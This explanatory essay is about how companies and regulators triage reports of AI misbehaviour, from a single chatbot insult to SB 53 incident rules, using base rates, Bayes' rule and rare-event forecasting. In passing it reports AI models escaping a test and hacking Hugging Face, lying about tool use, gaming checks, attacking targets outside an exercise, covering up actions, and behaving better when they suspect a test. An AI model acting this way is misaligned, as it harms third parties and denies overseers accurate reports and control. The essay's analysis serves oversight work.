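| Bad intent | Whether someone could exploit the flaw | Bringing up questions about attackers |
| Child sexual abuse material | Whether the report involves any, real or synthetic | Stopping the submission and directing the person to the proper authorities |
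| System | The developer, model and version | Finding the right recipients |
| Session (optional) | An identifier for the conversation | Letting the developer find its logs |
| Impact | A broad category, such as psychological harm, then a narrower one, such as harassment | Sending the report to the right specialists |
| Severity | Separate ratings for individuals and for society | Catching harms that are small for one person but large in total |
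| Evidence (optional) | Steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, and files with a description of each | Letting the recipient test the claim |
| Policy (optional) | Any rule the behaviour may have broken, with links to the company's policies | Comparing the behaviour with a stated standard |
| Disclosure (optional) | Whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to | Deciding how urgent it is |

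The session field may be the most useful one for triage. An engineer at the developer could use it to open the cover-letter conversation and quickly see whether the user had asked for a cruel hiring manager. But an outside recipient would have only the identifier, because the logs would stay with the company. A FLARE-AI report can also contain a faked screenshot, however many fields are filled in.

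The separate severity ratings came from academic researchers, who gave the example of sycophancy, which may look minor in one conversation but become serious across millions. They were more sceptical about a field for "responsible factors", in which reporters say whether the training data, user feedback or system prompt caused the problem. A user of a closed model usually can't know this. Outsiders can describe an output and measure how often it occurs, but they will often have to guess at the cause.

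When the form is complete, FLARE-AI produces a report that other software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, and then choose whether to send it and to whom. Based on the answers, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the developer of any model named, to a coordinator such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University if there is a security hole, and to public incident databases if harm has already happened. It can also convert the report into the formats some of these organisations use.

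Longpre and colleagues describe automatic delivery to dozens of organisations, but much of this was still a demonstration when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that visitors could complete the form, download a report and browse a guide to other reporting channels. The last step listed suitable recipients, but FLARE-AI could deliver reports only to the few that had agreed to accept them. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the problems they ran into. Nobody had yet measured whether the tool led to more reports or faster repairs.

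### What companies say they would have to read

Companies have good reasons to worry about a tool that makes reporting easier. Google's Chrome security team already gets many reports written partly or wholly by AI. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the staff who sort them, calls them "often nonsense". Typical signs include functions that don't exist, references to irrelevant past flaws, and one person sending dozens of reports in a day. The guide lets staff give these reports lower priority than good ones that look human-written, and skip detailed analysis unless there is a simple demonstration that looks workable or a plausible record of a crash.

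A longer form won't keep such reports out, because a language model can fill in 30 fields as easily as six. Sending one report to many places could make things worse. If a bad report takes half an hour to reject, someone who spends perhaps a minute sending it to 12 organisations uses up six hours of other people's time.

Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that even honest reports could flood the system if many were near-identical, with slightly different prompts or outputs. They suggested software that matches reports by meaning. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it could take a careful researcher a day or more to fill in forms for a dozen affected organisations. FLARE-AI would save the researcher that time, but each recipient would still have to judge the report, unless the recipients trusted one another enough to share the work.

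Chrome's rule suggests that companies could fairly limit the burden by asking for evidence that is hard to produce without a real problem. This might be a working demonstration for a browser, or a logged conversation or a failure rate over many runs for a chatbot. McGregor and colleagues also favour a reputation system that would give priority to people whose earlier reports were sound. Both ideas would disadvantage the cover-letter user, who has one screenshot and has never reported anything before, so companies would still need a simple channel for ordinary complaints.

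Disclosure also has security risks. A report with exact steps for getting weapons advice out of a model is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the flaw, and a database of such reports would be an obvious target. Longpre and colleagues reduce the database risk by not storing reports centrally, but a report sent to a dozen organisations can still leak from any of them. These risks are a strong reason to restrict the details of dangerous jailbreaks for a while, but not to keep an insult about a cover letter secret.

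### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require reports of some incidents, but these are much graver than what most users will see. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

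The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by loss of control of a model or by someone accessing its weights without authorisation, altering them or stealing them. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The fourth doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to prompt this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

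The cover-letter insult falls far short of this standard. The New York Times linked conversations with ChatGPT to mental health crises and deaths, but GPT-4o's flattery probably doesn't meet the standard either, unless someone could show that OpenAI had lost control of the model and that this caused a death or injury. It's also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol telling its later self to mislead users would qualify, because the law covers deception of the developer.

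Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for the public and developers. The person reporting gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public.

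A user's complaint to the company could also start the 15-day reporting period, but only if it leads the company to discover a critical safety incident. The law's definitions don't cover what counts as discovering one. A company that closes a true report as a prank could argue that it never discovered an incident, so its triage partly determines whether it has a duty to report. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties and might well reject that argument, but would first have to learn about the case.

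The public can't obtain the reports themselves through public records requests, and the copies lawmakers receive may leave out trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will publish its own report on the incidents it hears about. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law gives no protection from retaliation to outside firms that evaluate models, so it doesn't provide the safe harbour that Longpre and his co-authors wanted.

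The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers less extreme events. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which include a single death or serious harm to one person's health. Under the code, signatories send a first report to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. They also agree to look for incidents in sources such as social media posts and to make it easier for users to report them. A user's report could therefore start this process, though the company still makes the first decision about whether the event was serious and whether its model was involved.

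In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state didn't think the hack met SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company may have been sincere, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes an expert who thought the requirement could also hold back smaller competitors.

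California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In September, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) covered Governor Gavin Newsom's order for new safety rules, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI. As of November, California was still deciding how to put its own law into practice, including how to triage information about AI incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

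## What base rates can settle

The case for suspecting users first rests on a base rate, which is how often a cause occurs in a particular population, before anyone considers the details of one case. Suppose that at some company, users deliberately provoked 80% of reported insults, deployment bugs caused 15%, and model failures caused 5%. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out faked screenshots and insults with more than one cause.) An engineer who has only the cover-letter screenshot should then think the user probably provoked the insult.

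### One rerun against a strong default

The engineer opens a session with no earlier messages or stored memories, pastes in the plain request for help with a cover letter, and gets an insult too. How much this should change the engineer's mind depends on how likely a second insult was under each possible cause. If the user had provoked the first insult with a message that the engineer didn't copy, the chance of a second is perhaps 2%. It might be 30% if a bug is still on the servers, and 40% if the model's weights make it prone to insults.

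It's easiest to see what follows by imagining 1,000 such reports.

| Cause | Reports | Chance that the insult recurs | Reports in which it recurs | Share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User manipulation | 800 | 2% | 16 | 20% |
| Deployment bug | 150 | 30% | 45 | 56% |
| Model failure | 50 | 40% | 20 | 25% |

The insult recurs in 81 of the 1,000 cases, and users provoked it in only 16 of those. User provocation had seemed the most likely explanation, but after this check, which takes about a minute, it is the least likely.

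Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. The probability of a cause given a test result is its probability before the test, times the probability of the result if the cause is present, divided by the overall probability of the result. For the deployment bug, that is 0.15 × 0.30 / 0.081, or about 56%.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the initial 80%. An engineer who had started out 95% sure that the user was to blame, with 4% for a bug and 1% for the model, would drop to 54% after the same result. The conclusion depends much more on the 2%. If the "fresh" session had quietly loaded the user's stored memories, an old instruction to be brutal could have produced both insults. Raising the 2% to 10% to allow for this would keep the probability of user manipulation at 55%. The engineer should therefore use any spare effort to make sure the session is fresh.

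A polite reply would have changed the engineer's estimate much less. Users provoked the insult in 784 of the 919 reports where it doesn't recur, or 85%, which is only slightly above the initial 80%. The other 135 are real faults that didn't show up on one try, and a company that closed every report after one clean rerun would miss them all. The faults in this invented example also appear unusually often, so a clean rerun would be even weaker evidence against a rarer fault.

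### Three rates for one chatbot

The engineer still needs a source for the 80%, and companies don't publish what share of their reports comes from each cause. People tend to use whatever rate they have seen, which may be a rate for something else.

In one week, the invented chatbot from earlier produces 10 unprovoked insults in a million ordinary conversations, and pranksters provoke another 2,000. People who are insulted without provocation are fairly likely to complain, so we can suppose that five of the 10 do. The pranksters got what they wanted, so only one in 200 presses thumbs-down, which makes 10 reports. But pranksters like to show others what they got, so they post 200 of their insults publicly, while the people who were insulted without provocation post two.

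| Rate | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked insults per ordinary conversation | 10 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Unprovoked insults as a share of reports to the company | 5 in 15 | 33% |
| Unprovoked insults as a share of public posts | 2 in 202 | 1% |

An engineer who applied the 1% from public posts to the feedback queue would underestimate the unprovoked share by a factor of more than 30. The share may be lower than 1% among posts that go viral.

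A cause's share of the reports in any channel depends on the number of outputs it produces multiplied by the chance that people report each one there, compared with the same product for every other cause. So a low rate per reply doesn't make a report doubtful by itself. If the company made provoked and unprovoked insults both 10 times rarer, and people's reporting habits stayed the same, a third of the reports would still be about unprovoked insults. Even if a model does something less than once in a million replies, the company can't conclude that a screenshot of it is probably fake without considering how many people fake screenshots.

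Even a company's own staff don't report everything. AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that an automated monitor of OpenAI's internal coding agents caught every incident staff had raised and others they hadn't.

All three rates can change when a company releases a new model. Williams and colleagues published misbehaviour rates for several versions of GPT-5 in real ChatGPT use, as measured by AI graders. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools, which includes claiming to have used a tool when the model hadn't, rose from 65 to about 207 per 100,000 replies, while "confirmation hacking" fell from 45 to about 18. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between those two versions. Hateful content rose from 11 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 38 under GPT-5.1, then fell to 18 and rose again to 39.

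Suppose an engineer found that GPT-5.2 was at fault in 5% of complaints about tools. If the rate of lying then tripled, as above, and nothing else changed, the figure would rise to about 14%. Other things usually change too, because a new model attracts people who want to test its limits and may come with new serving software. An engineer should treat any figure from before a release as out of date until new reports confirm it.

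These published rates don't distinguish between the causes either. Williams and colleagues found 63 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but didn't say how many of the users had asked for abusive text.

### One in seven million

When Google defended AI Overviews in May 2024, it said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in seven million "unique queries" for which an Overview appeared. Google counted an Overview as a violation if it contained information that was potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise against its policies, so the figure is not an error rate, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

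An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, wouldn't count. Google didn't say whether it had counted the advice to put glue on pizza. On accuracy, it said only that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its tests, and it gave no number for either. Featured snippets are an older search feature that also picks out key information from web pages.

The word "unique" presumably means that Google counted each query once, however many people typed it. A harmful Overview would then add one to the count whether 100,000 people saw it or only one did. Nobody outside Google can convert the figure into a rate per answer shown without knowing which queries had the violations.

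The figure also covers only the violations that Google found. Even if a company finds none, it has to check about 21 million queries to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in seven million. Staff can't read that many Overviews, so Google probably relied on software, complaints from users, or both. It didn't say how many violations these methods would miss.

If the rate is one in seven million, and it applies to answers as well as queries, a billion answers would contain about 143 violations. Google mentioned billions of searches a day in the same post, though not all of them produce an Overview. Even at such a low rate, users could therefore take real screenshots of harmful answers all year round.

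The same arithmetic also partly supports Google's suspicion. If 1,000 people faked a harmful Overview while Google served a billion real answers, the fakes would outnumber the real violations by seven to one. Google said there were a very large number of faked screenshots, so anyone who saw a shocking example on social media that month had good reason to doubt it. They had much less reason to doubt a screenshot of an Overview that got a date wrong.

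Wrong answers are far more common than policy violations. At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews by running 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written by OpenAI. The Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times's April 2026 article. One Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986.

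Oumi's 9% rate of wrong answers is about 630,000 times Google's rate of one in seven million, but both could be right. Oumi counted wrong answers to difficult questions, while Google counted policy violations across whatever people searched for. The figures are also almost two years apart.

Google objected that some of SimpleQA's answers were wrong and that its questions didn't reflect what people actually search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied that the scores of Google's models on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. This is a decent answer to the first objection but doesn't answer the second, because the corrected version consists of about a quarter of the same questions.

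Oumi's sample began with 4,326 searches, but Webb explained that the company assessed only Overviews whose citations all pointed to exact passages its software could find. That left 1,609 queries for the newer model, and only 158 gave usable results under both models. On those 158, wrong answers fell from 11% with the older model to 6% with the newer one, so the improvement probably wasn't just a change in which queries Oumi could assess. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer was correct, and people checked a small sample of its decisions.

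The newspaper article also said that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That is roughly what you get by applying the 9% to all of Google's five trillion searches a year. But many searches don't produce an Overview, and a search for a shop's opening hours isn't like the difficult questions in SimpleQA. The true number may well be large, but nobody can calculate it from that test.

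### Estimating what hardly ever happens

AI developers' own safety tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives results on conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Such tests are useful for comparing two models, but an engineer can't use the results in Bayes' rule as the probability of an unprovoked insult.

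Counting misbehaviour in ordinary conversations avoids this, but only for behaviour common enough to turn up in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to extrapolate from a small test to rarer behaviour. Their method uses each prompt's probability of producing the bad output, which they call the elicitation probability. Even a prompt that has drawn a clean reply has some such probability, and researchers can measure it when it is tiny, either by reading the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies.

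The worst prompt in a set of 1,000 will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the worst in a set of 100. Jones and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of the worst prompt's probability, without its minus sign, tends to shrink by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, researchers measure the first two rows, see that the value falls from 10 to 7, and multiply by 0.7 again for each later row.

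| Number of prompts | Logarithm for the worst prompt, without the minus sign | Chance of the bad output on that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.9 | 1 in 134 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.43 | 1 in 31 |

A company that tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong. The forecast is that among 100,000 users, somebody is likely to write a prompt that goes wrong about one time in 31. Jones and colleagues make their forecasts by taking the 10 highest probabilities in the test, converting each one by taking logarithms twice, and fitting a straight line through the results.

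The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all set-ups, some with as few as 100 prompts, 72% were that close. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the prompts.

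An estimate within a factor of 10 is imprecise but may be good enough for triage. An engineer who doesn't know whether to expect an insult once in a thousand replies or once in a billion would learn a lot from an estimate of between one in 10,000 and one in a million. For the cover-letter report, the engineer could generate 1,000 ordinary requests for help with cover letters and measure the chance of "pathetic" appearing in the reply to each. Nobody has published a test of the method on insults, though. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts and the real ones came from the same source. Pranksters change their prompts when their first attempts fail, so the forecast would be more accurate for ordinary users.

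OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. For GPT-5.4, its researchers fixed their forecasts for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

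In their worst forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the live system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The simulation's forecasts were also compared with a simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the simpler forecast scored slightly better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was closer on eight of those. So the previous model's base rate is often a good enough forecast, but an engineer can't tell from the old figures alone when it no longer is.

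Outsiders can do a rougher version of this exercise using public conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A researcher who doubts a company's claim that some behaviour is rare could use this method to check it, at least for chatbots and fairly common behaviour.

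OpenAI says that even with its private data, it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The rate Google gave for policy violations is 35 times lower. The measurements also depend on AI graders, which often need to read a model's reasoning to recognise deception. If later models reason less openly, measured rates of deception may fall without any improvement in behaviour.

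By 2026, some developers were putting rates like these in their system cards. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). With counts this small, chance could easily move Astra's total by about 10 in either direction, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The monitor flagged milder misbehaviour much more often, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

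Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so it may have behaved better in the simulation than it would with a real user. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model.

Small changes in a task can also change a rate greatly. The same card describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Astra worked on simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Because the rate depends so much on the instructions, an engineer who receives a report of Astra overstepping needs to know what the user's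 instructions said.

Anthropic gave a much lower figure for one kind of deception. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, says automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The true rate could be higher, because a good cover-up is hard for a monitor to detect.

These rates are all per reply or per task, so to find the share of reports that are the model's fault, a company would have to properly investigate every report in a random sample. Its old triage records aren't a safe substitute, because any real fault that an engineer mistook for a prank is recorded as a prank.

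### When a small chance is enough

Whether to investigate depends on how much harm the problem would do, as well as on an accurate estimate of its probability. A 5% chance that the model deletes people's files calls for a different response than a 5% chance that it misspells a name.

The usual rule is to investigate when the probability of a fault (*p*) multiplied by the loss from missing it (*L*) is greater than the cost of investigating (*C*). An investigation is therefore justified when *p* is above *C* / *L*.

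Before the rerun in the cover-letter report, the engineer gave model failure only a 5% chance. A first look at the weights might take two days and cost $3,000. If the model does have a habit of insulting people, missing it might cost $200,000, because the company will lose customers and may train the next model on replies that contain the same habit. At those figures, the expected cost of ignoring the report is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, so the company should pay the $3,000 even though the user is still by far the most likely cause. The same is true for any probability of model failure above 1.5%.

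That assumes the engineer will find the fault if it exists. If a two-day look finds only half of such faults, the expected benefit drops to $5,000. This is still enough to justify looking, but the lowest probability that would justify it doubles to 3%.

The rule also helps engineers decide which check to run first. A full audit of the training rewards might cost $30,000, which is more than the $10,000 expected loss from a 5% chance of losing $200,000. The rerun costs almost nothing. If the insult recurs, the probability of a model failure rises to about 25% and the expected loss to about $50,000, so the audit becomes worth paying for. An engineer who skipped the rerun because users are usually to blame would not find out that the audit was justified.

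If more reports pass the test than a team has time to investigate, it can rank them by expected loss avoided per day of work. Investigating the cover-letter report would avoid an expected loss of $10,000 and take two days, which works out to $5,000 a day. Another report might take one day to investigate and have a 60% chance of revealing a real fault that would cost $5,000 to miss, which works out to $3,000 a day. The cover-letter report should go first, although it's only one-twelfth as likely to reveal a real fault. When 50 people report the same insult, the team should treat the reports as one item, since a single investigation would cover them all.

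The weak point is *L*, because nobody knows in advance what a missed fault will cost. Someone worried enough can justify any investigation by imagining a catastrophe. If a missed fault might cost $10 billion, even a one-in-a-million chance of it justifies $10,000 of staff time, and a company could say that about almost every report it gets. A team can limit this by asking what harm the reported behaviour could plausibly lead to and by starting with quick checks, which are worthwhile even if *L* is modest.

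A company can also make *L* too small by counting only its own losses. Suppose it expects to pay $2,000 in refunds if the chatbot keeps insulting people, and ignores the harm to the people it insults. The expected loss is then $100, and an engineer following the rule would close the report.

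## Whether investigators can tell the causes apart

An engineer investigating the cover-letter insult can change one part of the process at a time and see whether the insult still appears.

| Test | If the insult stops | If the insult continues |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same request in a fresh session | Something in the old session mattered | The old session wasn't needed |
| Send the same prompt to the same model on another platform | The original platform's software or hardware is probably at fault | The prompt and the weights are probably enough to cause it |
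| Roll back a recent change | The change probably contributed | The change wasn't needed |
| Remove one line of the system prompt | The line probably contributed | The line wasn't needed, or another line has the same effect |

Starting a fresh session removes the user's earlier messages, but it can also remove a fault in the session itself. In spring 2026, a Claude Code bug kept deleting the model's old reasoning, but only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A fresh session would have worked normally, so an engineer could have wrongly blamed the user's earlier messages. Copying the user's messages into a new session helps tell these two causes apart. If the insult comes back, the messages are enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the old session may have been faulty.

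Comparing platforms only works if the engineer knows what else differs between them. Claude Code users and businesses that call the same model directly get the same weights, but only the Claude Code users get that product's harness and system prompt. If the insult appears in 1% of replies, the engineer also needs about 300 replies from each platform before finding no insults is good evidence that a platform is unaffected.

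Rollback gets harder when many changes could have caused the fault. Engineers often undo half of them, see whether the fault remains, and repeat with whichever half contains the cause. Six rounds can find one bad change among 64, but only if that change causes the fault on its own. The engineer also has to know what each rollback restores. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, brought back older weights.

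Removing single lines from a system prompt has a similar weakness. Suppose the cover-letter chatbot's prompt includes both "be blunt" and "don't soften criticism". The insult might still appear when an engineer removes either line alone, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither line caused it. Chance can also make a harmless line appear to be a cause. If an engineer tests 40 harmless lines with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about two will appear to matter.

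When there are many reports, the engineer can also group them by software version, hardware or user setting, as OpenAI did when it found mentions of goblins concentrated in the Nerdy personality. If an older type of chip handles 10% of conversations but produces 25% of complaints, complaints are three times as common on that chip as on the others. The chip still might not be the cause if, for example, the older chips mostly serve people with harder tasks. Running the same prompts on both types of chip would show whether it is.

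None of these tests can show what a user intended. If the insult recurs only when the user's earlier messages are included, the engineer still has to read those messages to judge whether the user was trying to provoke it. The tests also can't distinguish a faked screenshot from a real output that won't recur, so the engineer needs the logs to identify a fake.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

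OpenAI tried most of these methods in October 2025. Complaints about Codex had increased since around 15 September, when the company launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. Tibo wrote that neither the staff's own use nor the main product figures showed an immediate problem, but the team didn't understand the complaints well enough to dismiss them.

The team first simplified the system by removing more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of software on or off for some users), and was working on removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two users with the same complaint could easily have been using different software. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers.

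The company also publicised its rebuilt feedback command, because it wanted enough reports to notice if any one group of servers accounted for too many of them. The team it had assembled to investigate the complaints then ruled out or fixed each possible cause.

| Suspect | How OpenAI checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Tests on each type of hardware, and a statistical model of user retention | Slightly worse results, so OpenAI removed the hardware |
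| Summaries of long conversations | User feedback, usage figures and tests | More sessions were using them, and repeated summaries made the model less accurate |
| Failed file edits | Individual reports | The model sometimes deleted a file and created it again |
| Long waits | Server timings and individual reports | No general slowdown, but the model sometimes retried tasks with longer time limits |
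| The software that passes requests to the model | A review of over 100 code changes, and a comparison of the exact tokens sent over several months | Two extra line breaks, which OpenAI judged harmless |
| Codex versions, web search and prompt changes | Tests of each | No decline |

For its hardware check, OpenAI first looked at whether the share of people who kept using Codex from hour to hour varied with their version, operating system, subscription, server cluster or hardware. This was a crude measure of quality, because people stop using a coding tool for many reasons. But the team also ran the same tests on every type of hardware, and differences between users couldn't explain those results.

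The clearest fault was in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. A subtle bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model. OpenAI later attributed reports of Codex switching languages mid-sentence to this bug. In its example, an English explanation of code continues in Korean. The company believed the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so the bug can't explain most of the complaints.

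Tibo concluded that the complaints came from a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in how people used Codex, rather than one large cause. These fell into several of the usual categories. The old hardware and the sampling bug were deployment faults, while the deleted files came from the model's own behaviour, which OpenAI planned to correct in future models. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's tests favoured simpler set-ups. OpenAI didn't estimate how many complaints each cause explained, so nobody outside the company can tell whether together they explain most of the complaints.

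### A fault that the search missed

Another fault was active throughout that October. Fitch, the outside developer whose report led to a fix within a day, describes it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Codex often starts other programs on the user's computer, and some of these find the libraries they need through settings called environment variables. A security measure in Codex deleted some of these settings, without a warning, before the main program started. The other programs still ran, but some fell back on much slower libraries.

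In Fitch's benchmark, one calculation took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it, so the fault made it take about 11 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some work on graphics chips, but gives no timings for these.

OpenAI confirmed the fault. In its release notes, it reported slowdowns of more than 10 times and thanked Fitch for the investigation. In its note on the fix, the company said it had introduced the security measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known problem. It also cited an earlier report, so Fitch may not have been the first to run into the fault.

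This doesn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion that there was no single large cause. The first faulty version came out on 1 October, about two weeks after complaints began to rise, and the fault only affected people whose software depended on the deleted settings. It would also have made Codex seem more slow than stupid. The fault might still explain some of the complaints about long waits, because a model whose commands suddenly take 11 times as long could well keep retrying them with longer time limits, as OpenAI saw in a few reports. That is a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of those reports with the affected computers.

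OpenAI's methods were badly suited to finding this fault. Its engineers could trace a conversation to the server that ran the model, but the problem was on the user's computer. They had also tested every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43, but those tests would have revealed the problem only on a computer that needed the missing settings. A week of testing that finds no large cause therefore rules out only the causes the tests could have detected.

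### The dispute over Claude Code

Anthropic had a more public argument with its users in 2026. In early April, a user complained on the code-hosting site GitHub that Claude had regressed so badly that it couldn't be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

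The complaint drew on an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the analysis to Laurenzo. The developer Ben Vanik (2026) posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and noted that Claude had produced it from his own logs.

The analysis found that Claude had started editing code without looking at it properly first. Between 30 January and 12 February, it read 6.6 files for every edit. Between 8 and 23 March, it read 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read, up from 6%. Vanik also had to interrupt it 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file), up from 0.9.

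The analysis attributed the decline to a loss of reasoning. Claude Code had gradually stopped showing the model's reasoning in early March, which according to the analysis "correlates precisely" with the decline. Each block of reasoning carries a digital signature, which stayed in the logs after the text was gone. In 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971), so it could be used to estimate how much hidden reasoning there was. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

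Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team disputed the diagnosis. He said the change in early March only hid the reasoning and didn't reduce it, but he acknowledged two other changes that could have reduced it. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude Code began using "adaptive thinking" by default, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons. In early March, Anthropic also lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Cherny told users who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting, and Anthropic closed the complaint.

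Anthropic's postmortem, published on 23 April, attributed the complaints to three product changes. The dates show how much of the decline those changes can explain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | Claude reads 6.6 files per edit in Vanik's logs |
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 launches, with adaptive thinking on by default |
| 13 February – 7 March | Claude reads 2.8 files per edit |
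| 4 March | **Anthropic lowers the default effort** (Cherny dates this to 3 March) |
| 5–12 March | Reasoning disappears from view in Vanik's logs |
| 8–23 March | Claude reads 2.0 files per edit |
| 26 March | **A bug begins deleting old reasoning from sessions that have been idle** |
| 1 April | Vanik's data end |
| 7 and 10 April | Anthropic restores the higher effort setting, then fixes the bug |
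| 16 April | **Anthropic adds a line to the system prompt to limit the length of replies**, and removes it on 20 April |

The three changes in bold are the ones Anthropic named. None of them can explain the fall in reads per edit during February. In Vanik's weekly figures, the ratio fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 1.6 in the week of 30 March, and about two-thirds of that drop had happened by the week of 23 February.

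Adaptive thinking fits the February dates much better, but so does the new model, Opus 4.6, which came out the same day. Because the weights and the reasoning mode changed together, Vanik's logs can't be used to separate their effects. The obvious test would have been to run the old tasks on both the previous model and Opus 4.6 with a fixed amount of reasoning.

### How far to trust the logs

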